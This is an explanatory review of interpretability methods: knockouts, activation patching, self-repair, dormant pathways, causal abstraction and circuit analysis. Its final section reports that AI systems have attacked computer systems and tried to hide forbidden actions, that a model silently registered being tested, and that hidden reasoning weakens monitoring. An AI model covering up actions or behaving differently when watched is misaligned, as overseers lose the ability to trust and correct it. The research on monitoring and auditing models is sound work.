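In "Beats Music is owned by", the position of "owned" can read from "Music" in one layer, and "by" can read from "owned" in the next. A toy model with two layers and one attention head per layer shows how much a knockout can miss. Suppose the state at "Music" contains 4 points of support for "Apple". In layer 1, "owned" copies 3 of these. In layer 2, "by" splits its attention equally between "Music" and "owned", so it receives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 points.

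| Blocked connection | Support for "Apple" at "by" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | – |
| "by" reading from "Music" in layer 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "owned" reading from "Music" in layer 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 3.5 |

When only the direct connection is blocked, softmax moves all of the attention to "owned", which passes the full 3 points to "by". The support falls by only 14%, even though all of it came from the subject.

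A wider window also blocks information that moves directly from "Music" to "by" in neighbouring layers. But information relayed through "owned" still reaches "by" however many layers the window covers, because that route doesn't use the blocked edges.

In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) blocked attention from the answer position to the question in all 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, accuracy on 250 yes/no questions fell only from 58.8% to 53.2%. They explain in an appendix that the punctuation and instructions after the question can still attend to it and pass its content on. The knockout therefore measures how much the model gains from attending to the question directly, on top of whatever reaches the answer position through those later tokens.

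When the question came before the image, the same knockout had no measurable effect, while blocking the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the answer then depends on the image and not on a direct reading of the question. The question may still influence the answer indirectly, because the image tokens come after it and the same study shows that it changes their hidden states. Blocking the image may therefore also keep some information about the question from reaching the answer position.

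Wider windows also do more general damage. Geva and colleagues found relation and subject information flowing in the same order with nearly every window from 1 to 21 layers, but they note that a model with many blocked edges can't combine the words of the prompt properly. This makes it hard to attribute a large drop with a 21-layer window to the loss of one particular fact.

To test for a relay, researchers can block the connections that feed it, as in the last two rows of the table. Blocking every later position from attending to the subject from a given layer onwards cuts off all relays that have not yet picked up the information. If this does much more damage than blocking only the last position from attending to the subject, relays probably matter. Geva and colleagues point out that leakage doesn't undermine their positive results, since a connection whose removal damages the answer is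 critical even if some information takes another route.

### Attention on the first token

Blocking the first token can instead make an effect look too large. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest attention weight in 98% of heads, though this token usually contains little information about the task.

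One explanation is that heads need a way to do nothing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the hidden state. For example, one head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a model to put most of its attention on the first token. In the task it studies, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a special trigger token and zero everywhere else. The content tokens can't all have values near zero, because the model needs them at the trigger. So any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every other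 position. If the weights don't have to sum to one, a model can solve the task without attending to the first token at all. The proof covers only this artificial task and doesn't show that every language model head that attends mostly to the first token is inactive.

If a head is inactive in this way, blocking its attention to the first token activates it. Suppose it gives the first token a weight of 0.96 and spreads the remaining 0.04 over the rest of the prompt. After the knockout, the other weights grow 25-fold and the head adds a full-sized output that it normally never produces. A nine-layer window in the largest GPT-2 contains 225 heads, so a knockout across the window may add many such outputs at once.

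The results from GPT-2 and GPT-J fit this explanation. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the relation had a larger effect when it came first in the prompt, and that this effect was spread more evenly across the layers. Transferring one piece of information should involve only certain layers, whereas inactive heads can occur at almost any depth.

Leaving the first token readable avoids most of the disturbance. Adding neutral text before the prompt would also help, because the first token would then belong to neither the subject nor the relation. A third option is to run a control knockout, as Abhinandan and colleagues did. They blocked random stretches of text as long as the question, and accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. But a random stretch that receives little attention is a weak control for one that receives a lot, so it would be better to match the total attention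 weight as well as the number of tokens.

### Later layers that compensate

A component may matter in an ordinary run even if deleting it has little effect, because later layers can compensate for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this on factual prompts from CounterFact in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They replaced one sublayer's output at the last position with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct contributions of all later sublayers to the original answer changed.

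Experiments that deleted attention layers showed two kinds of compensation. In the examples studied, another attention layer increased its support for the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was missing. These responses were strongest for middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle attention layer normally adds 2 points to "Apple", deleting it would then lower the final score by only about 0.6.

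Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for individual attention heads in several model families and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, the model has repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so that the model did better without the head.

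Some of the repair doesn't come from another head or MLP at all. Before the final readout, the model divides the hidden state by a scale $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the state, so the division shrinks everything else less than before. If $S'$ is the new scale,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

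If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore repairs more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The effect of removing a head's output depends on what replaces it. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing the output with zeros shortened the state on all of the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most, while using an output from unrelated text did so on 91% of them. For another head, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token.

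Rescaling multiplies all logits by nearly the same factor, so it shouldn't change which of the 13 emotions ranks first in the study by Tak and colleagues. Compensation by later sublayers could change the ranking, so it may explain why no single attention output mattered much in Llama 8B and Gemma 9B. The other possible reason is that these models spread the information over several layers.

Researchers can separate these explanations by deleting a component while holding all later components at their normal outputs. If this damages the answer much more than an ordinary knockout does, the later components were compensating. However, this method misses the indirect damage that the deletion would normally cause through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct ones, so for those layers the method would miss nearly all of the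 effect.

Ranking components by their direct contributions can give a very different order from ranking them by the effects of interventions. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these rankings in two reward models, which score the quality of another model's answers. The average rank correlation was −0.26 in one and −0.03 in the other, so components with larger direct contributions did not tend to have larger effects when replaced. Nadaf suspects that redundant pathways compensate for the replaced components.

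### States the model never produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching often creates states the model could not have reached by itself, although the method assumes it could. Suppose all natural states of one kind lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). A patch that takes its first number from the natural state (1, 0) and its second from the natural state (0, 1) creates (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. In real models, Grant and colleagues found unnatural states after adding an average difference between two groups, after rebuilding states with sparse autoencoders, and after swapping a trained direction.

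An unnatural state is harmless if its unusual features don't affect later layers. Otherwise, it can activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small network that assigns a state to class A if any of three units is active. They then add the average difference between the classes to two examples of class B.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score for A |
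|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first altered state reaches class A through unit 3, which no natural example activates. The intervention still seems to work perfectly, because both altered states end up in class A. The effect through unit 3 disappears when Grant and colleagues move the altered state back among natural class A states.

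Emotion vectors are also differences between averages, so steering with them carries this risk, particularly at high strengths. Swapping a whole hidden state is safer in one respect, because the inserted vector comes from a real run. But the combination is still unnatural, since the last position may now represent a story about a knife while the others represent one about a cobbler. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this mismatch among the reasons a patch can fail, along with redundant circuits and information spread over several directions. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the state lacks the emotion.

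Unnatural states can also have delayed consequences. In an extended version of the small network, the same patch gives the expected answer in one context and a third, unrelated answer in another. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far a patch moves the state and trying it in several settings. They also trained patches with a penalty for straying from natural states. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the patches' success. They stress that this lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

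### The dispute over dormant pathways

Patching a single direction within a hidden state can mislead even if the change is small. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output as if it had altered a particular feature, when it actually activated a dormant pathway.

Patching along a direction can mislead by activating a part of the state that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a state has two relevant numbers. The first is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but later layers don't use it. The second is 0 for every landmark, but a large value would make the model answer "Paris". The model's normal answer comes from somewhere else. Patching the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a Paris prompt, with state (1, 0), into a Rome prompt, with state (−1, 0), gives the new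 state (0, 1). The second number is no longer 0, so the model may answer "Paris". It then looks as if the diagonal direction represents the city, although the model never uses it for that purpose.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its patches. Neither side rejects patching directions altogether. Makelov and colleagues say it can still be informative with additional evidence, and Wu and colleagues credit their examples with advancing the field. It is still an open question how often a search for a direction finds a dormant pathway in a real model.

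### Right answers through planted pathways

To settle this, researchers would need to know which interventions work for the right reason. Liu and Chen, in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), created such cases by planting pathways in four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^{\top}x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set the threshold $b$ above the largest value of $u^{\top}x$ on any test prompt, so the unit stays silent unless an intervention pushes the state beyond its usual range. Some pathways used new units, while others acted through existing neurons. In the hardest version, each of 128 neurons stayed within its normal range and only their combination was unusual.

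The tasks were to choose a verb that agrees with its subject ("The keys near the cabinet" should lead to "are") and to choose between "he" and "she". After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

They then tested whether researchers could have detected these cases without knowing about the planted pathways. One approach measures the distance from the patched state to the nearest natural state. Their own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, limits every later MLP neuron at the last position to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. A variant first moves the later activity as a whole towards similar natural runs. The table gives the range of average AUROC scores across models and tasks, where 0.5 means guessing.

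| Detector | Planted pathway visible in individual neurons | Every neuron within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving towards natural runs, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than guessing at separating misleading patches from genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can switch the answer after a small, typical-looking change, whereas genuine successes often need a larger one. This is a problem for automatic checks like the one in Nadaf's software, which flags a patch as suspicious if it has a large effect and leaves the state far from natural ones. Nadaf uses Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. It did somewhat better than nearest-neighbour distance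 in GPT-2 and in most of the Pythia tests on pronouns, but scored well below 0.5, the level for guessing, in most tests of Qwen2.5-7B.

The high scores in the left column partly result from the test's design. When the new units are normally silent, limiting each neuron to its natural range is almost the same as switching off the planted pathway. Liu and Chen therefore treat these cases as a sanity check and the right column as the real test, which no detector passes reliably.

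Patches were more misleading when the direction being swapped was trained. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping two states along it gives the expected answer. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with planted pathways visible in individual neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, the share was only 0.2% to 7% for verb agreement. For pronouns it was nearly all, but a penalty for unusual activity in later layers reduced it to under 5%.

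In unmodified models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and none of the successes from swapping whole states did. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was not allowed to use the direction an ordinary DAS search had found. About 30% of its successes on verb agreement looked suspicious, although nobody knows which mechanism is correct in that case.

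These results partly support both sides. As Makelov and colleagues warned, an optimised search readily uses a dormant pathway if one exists, but Liu and Chen found little sign that ordinary patches depend on one. The second finding is weaker than it looks because the test can miss such pathways. In models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of those visible in individual neurons but at most 2.6% of those hidden in combinations of neurons. It also didn't cover pathways through attention or at other positions.

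### Effects that depend on other components

A component may not have one fixed effect, even when the states are natural and later layers don't compensate. In the relay example, the direct connection from "Music" to "by" raises the support from 3.0 to 3.5 points when the relay works, but adds 2 points when the relay is blocked. Damaging the connection in a normal run would therefore give an effect of 0.5, while restoring it in a fully blocked run would give 2.

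The difference of 1.5 is an interaction effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the usual patching estimate includes such interactions, so it doesn't measure a component's contribution in isolation. They prove that the interaction grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and that it is negligible if the model behaves almost linearly between them. This is another reason to prefer closely matched prompts to zeros, noise or unrelated texts. The event descriptions in the emotion study are not closely matched, so their hidden states are probably far apart.

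Vaidyanathan and colleagues find that attempts to solve the problem by changing the estimator or grouping components differently fail in predictable ways. For two components, researchers can measure all four combinations, as in the relay table, but 20 components have more than a million combinations, and interactions can involve three or more components at once.

### Testing only correct answers

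The main studies of facts and emotions analysed only correct answers, so they don't reveal why models fail.

Explaining a model's errors requires examining the prompts it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 factual prompts correctly, and the subject's state contains the right attribute in 57 of those 60. Enrichment then looks essential, but missing enrichment may not explain the 40 errors. If the state also contains the right attribute in 30 of those 40 cases, most of the errors arise later, when the model selects or extracts the attribute.

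Liu and Chen kept only prompts on which the correct answer had a clear lead. An intervention must have a larger effect to change such an answer, so success rates on these prompts may not apply to prompts where the model is less certain.

A stricter filter can build the result into the sample. For most of their probes, Abhinandan and colleagues chose 150 questions that the model got right when the question came after the image and wrong when it came before. The final probability of the correct answer was 0.85 with the image first and 0.14 with the question first, but choosing questions this way guaranteed a large gap. They present these cases as a way to examine the mechanism closely, not as typical. For the knockout, they chose 250 questions regardless of whether the model answered them correctly, so accuracy could rise as well as fall.

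Running the same intervention separately on correct and incorrect answers would be better still. For facts, researchers could take the subject's state from a failed prompt, insert it into another prompt about the same subject, and test whether the model can answer correctly using that state. For emotions, researchers would first need to separate clear errors from reasonable alternatives to the writer's label.

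### What each result allows us to conclude

| Intervention | After a large effect | After no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention edges | The answer depended on these edges, provided the first token stayed readable and a matched control did little. | The answer didn't need these edges while relays and earlier layers were available. |
| Deleting a sublayer output | The answer depended on this output, or the replacement value disrupted later layers. | The model could manage without this output, perhaps because later layers compensated. |
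| Swapping a whole hidden state | The inserted state can determine the answer in this context. | The inserted state wasn't enough in this context, though it may still contain the information. |
| Adding or swapping one direction | The model responds to this direction, but may not use it on ordinary text. | This change wasn't enough, though a stronger one or a different direction might be. |

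## Does finding a pathway explain the computation?

Suppose a knockout avoids all of these problems, and blocking attention from "by" to "Music" in the upper layers still makes "Apple" much less likely. The answer then depends on that connection, but we don't yet know what information it carries or how the model uses that information.

### Four claims of rising strength

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
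|---|---|---|
| This site matters. | The attention output of layer 10 matters for labelling emotions. | Deleting it does more damage than deleting comparable outputs. |
| This information passes here. | "by" reads information about the company from "Music". | Replacing only what passes here with its counterpart from another prompt changes the answer to match. |
| This component performs this operation. | Certain heads pick out the attribute that the relation asks for. | The component's output changes as predicted when each of its inputs changes, including on new facts. |
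| The model implements this algorithm. | The model represents the subject and the relation separately, then combines them. | Interventions on every step give the predicted answers, and rival algorithms predict different ones. |

The emotion experiments by Tak and colleagues support the first two claims. Deleting the attention output of layer 10 lowered accuracy, and swapping that output between descriptions often transferred the emotion. But the swap would also succeed if the model had already computed "fear" at an earlier position and layer 10 only passed it on. It could even succeed if layer 10 passed on facts about the knife and later MLPs computed the emotion from them. To show that layer 10 infers the emotion, researchers would have to know what enters the layer as well as what leaves it. Evidence about factual recall has a similar gap, because a layer can carry a fact without storing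 it.

### Matching a network to a simple causal model

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about algorithms, which Geiger and colleagues set out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, credit it with describing activation patching and path patching in a common causal language. A test has five steps:

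1. Write the proposed algorithm as a small causal model with a few variables.
2. Match each variable to a part of the network, such as the hidden state at one position and layer.
3. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt. In the small model, give one variable the value it has on the source prompt, and work out the answer to the base prompt.
4. Make the same change in the network by patching in the matching part from the source run. In this framework, the patch is called an interchange intervention.
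5. Repeat with many pairs and count how often the two answers agree.

If $N$ is the network, $H$ the small model, and $h$ the part of the network that matches variable $V$, the score over a set $P$ of pairs of base prompts $b$ and source prompts $s$ is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbb{1}\left[N(b;\, h \leftarrow h(s)) = H(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s))\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't.

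A simple model of factual recall has two variables, the subject $S$ and the relation $R$, and a rule $F(S, R)$ that gives the attribute. Enrichment suggests matching $S$ to the state at the subject's last token. The order in which information arrives in GPT-2 suggests matching $R$ to the last position's state in a layer where it has read the relation but not yet the subject. Take "The Colosseum is in the country of" as the base prompt and "The Louvre is in the city of" as the source. The two-variable model makes different predictions from a model in which each swapped state already contains the finished answer:

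| Copied from the Louvre prompt | Two-variable model | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Italy | Italy |
| Subject state | France | Paris |
| Relation state | Rome | Paris |
| Both | Paris | Paris |

"France" and "Rome" are the informative answers because neither prompt normally produces them. As researchers move the swap at the last position to higher layers, the answer should change from "Rome" to "Paris", because the state there comes to include the answer. If "Rome" never appears, the model may not represent the relation separately, or it may do so somewhere else.

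Afendulev and colleagues ran this kind of test on hybrid models, combining the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. A similar test could combine the pleasantness appraisal from the strawberry cobbler example, labelled "pride", with the other-agency appraisal from the housemate's attack, labelled "fear". The combination should give "joy".

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the network computes $F$. The three-step and additive accounts both combine a subject with a relation, so both would pass the test. To tell them apart, researchers could add a variable to the small model for the output that the subject-reading heads write to the last position. This output depends on the relation in the three-step account but not in a purely additive one. Researchers could swap the relation only in these heads' queries and check whether their output shifts from "Italy"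 to "Rome".

### A mapping that fits anything

For the match in step 2, researchers can use whole hidden states or train a function that translates a hidden state into the values of the variables and back. Training a function helps when the network mixes two variables in one vector, but it also makes agreement easier to achieve. According to Liu and Chen's summary, Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that a sufficiently expressive function can align any network with any algorithm.

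For example, a toy network could turn each prompt into a single code number and look up the answer in a table.

| Prompt | Code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum, city | 1 | Rome |
| Eiffel Tower, country | 2 | France |
| Eiffel Tower, city | 3 | Paris |
| Colosseum, country | 4 | Italy |

The network has memorised four cases and doesn't represent subject and relation separately. But a flexible mapping can translate case 1 into "Colosseum, city". If a researcher swaps "city" for "country", the mapping translates the new pair into case 4, and the network answers "Italy". Every such swap succeeds because the mapping itself separates subject from relation.

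One reply is to restrict the mapping in advance, for example by requiring that a change of relation add the same amount to the code for every subject. The toy network fails this test, because going from city to country adds 3 for the Colosseum and subtracts 1 for the Eiffel Tower. Another is to test the mapping on new facts. A dictionary with four entries fails this test because it has no entry for a new subject such as Big Ben.

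Neither requirement is enough on its own. A simple mapping may miss a variable that the network uses but encodes in a complicated way. A large enough mapping could learn some geography in training and then also work on new landmarks, much as a powerful probe can compute a label that the model never computed. A restricted mapping that works on new inputs is much better evidence, but researchers still need to compare it with alternatives.

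A network with random weights provides one such comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion, because it didn't correct for the many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test explanations of AI models against explicit rival hypotheses and to report the uncertainty. If a mapping reached 95% agreement on a trained model and 90% on a random one, most of its success would be weak evidence about what the model had learned.

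### The same components for different tasks

A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test whether it is necessary and sufficient for that behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also require that the same parts recur across examples of a task and that deleting them harm performance on that task more than on others.

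Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the John and Mary sentences, copying a colour from the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. They estimated the importance of each part of a model with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10% for each of 1,000 examples. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its examples.

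They then set whole circuits to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop on task $A$ after deleting the circuit for task $B$, and the other five tasks form the set $\mathcal{O}$, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \in \mathcal{O}} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if deleting the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and deleting the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points.

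| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP sublayers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP sublayers are consistent but barely specific, while circuits of neurons are specific but inconsistent. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, which might have been both consistent and specific, behaved much like neurons.

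The size of the units may account for much of the low specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP sublayers, so a circuit with a tenth of these parts has about 23. MLPs made up more than 90% of the circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models. Such a circuit can include most of the model's MLPs, so the circuits for any two tasks must overlap, and deleting either would damage almost anything the model does. In Llama 3.2 3B, the 17 parts common to all six circuits were 14 MLPs and three heads, one of which was an attention sink.

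Smaller sets of parts can be more specific, like the heads that Elhelo and Geva found for countries and capitals. Li and Subramani also found one such case, in which deleting the parts that belonged only to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, deleting the parts exclusive to its circuit hurt other tasks about as much as, or more than, the task itself.

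A mid-layer peak for facts or emotions can support a claim about which operation those layers perform only after comparison with other tasks. Preferably, these would be more similar to fact recall or emotion inference than Tak and colleagues' first-word task is.

Researchers also find different circuits depending on the method they use. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

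### Different circuits for the same task

If one method finds two different circuits for the same task, the model may have two mechanisms, or the circuits may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They created five conditions by drawing the tokens from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, or from a mixture. To find the circuits, they used ACDC, an automated method that removes the connections whose removal changes the output least. They ran it three times per condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

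Models seem to copy rare and common words in much the same way, although the circuits Bayat Makou and colleagues found for different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. Different connections don't necessarily mean different methods, since even repeated runs on the same band gave different circuits. Connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In interchange interventions, internal states from one band could replace those from another.

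Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch "phantom specialization". When several connections can do the same job, ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement showed the same pattern.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task in which one cue required copying from the prompt and another required a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate deletions had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss advantages on the copying task below about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, and they didn't cover specialisation at particular positions or in features within a component.

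The differences were visible only when the researchers kept the exact connections that ACDC had selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of each selected component. If a head has 100 outgoing connections and the circuit includes three, this adds 97 that the method had rejected. Keeping these extra connections raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

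Together, the two studies show that a list of the parts involved does not reliably identify the mechanism. A model can use the same MLPs for different computations in addition and science questions, and it can use different connections to perform the same computation when copying. The low consistency of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits could mean that each example has its own mechanism, or that many sets of neurons can serve one mechanism. Testing each example's circuit on other examples would help distinguish these possibilities.

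The same question applies to factual recall. Hochman and colleagues found alternative sets of early layers that could enrich the same subject, and Choe and colleagues found more early attention in Qwen than in Llama. The algorithm could still be the same despite these differences. If swapping the subject and the relation gave the predicted answers in every case, the two-variable model would hold for all of them, even though different parts implement it.

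### Working without a complete explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also continues to study model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

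Reading a model's output may become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what a model was representing when it acted and which parts of the context influenced its decision.

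A monitor only has to recognise internal states that accompany bad behaviour. It doesn't have to show that they cause it, as long as it stays accurate on new cases. An investigation into why a model acted as it did needs interventions, because a state can accompany a decision without influencing it. Neither requires working out the model's complete algorithm. But Lindsey doesn't consider current internal monitors reliable enough to serve as the main line of defence.

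Tools that turn hidden states into text illustrate the difficulty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

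Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

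Interpretable neurons would make it easier to test what a component does, but they wouldn't by themselves explain how a model performs a task, because the neurons in Li and Subramani's circuits varied so much from one example to the next.
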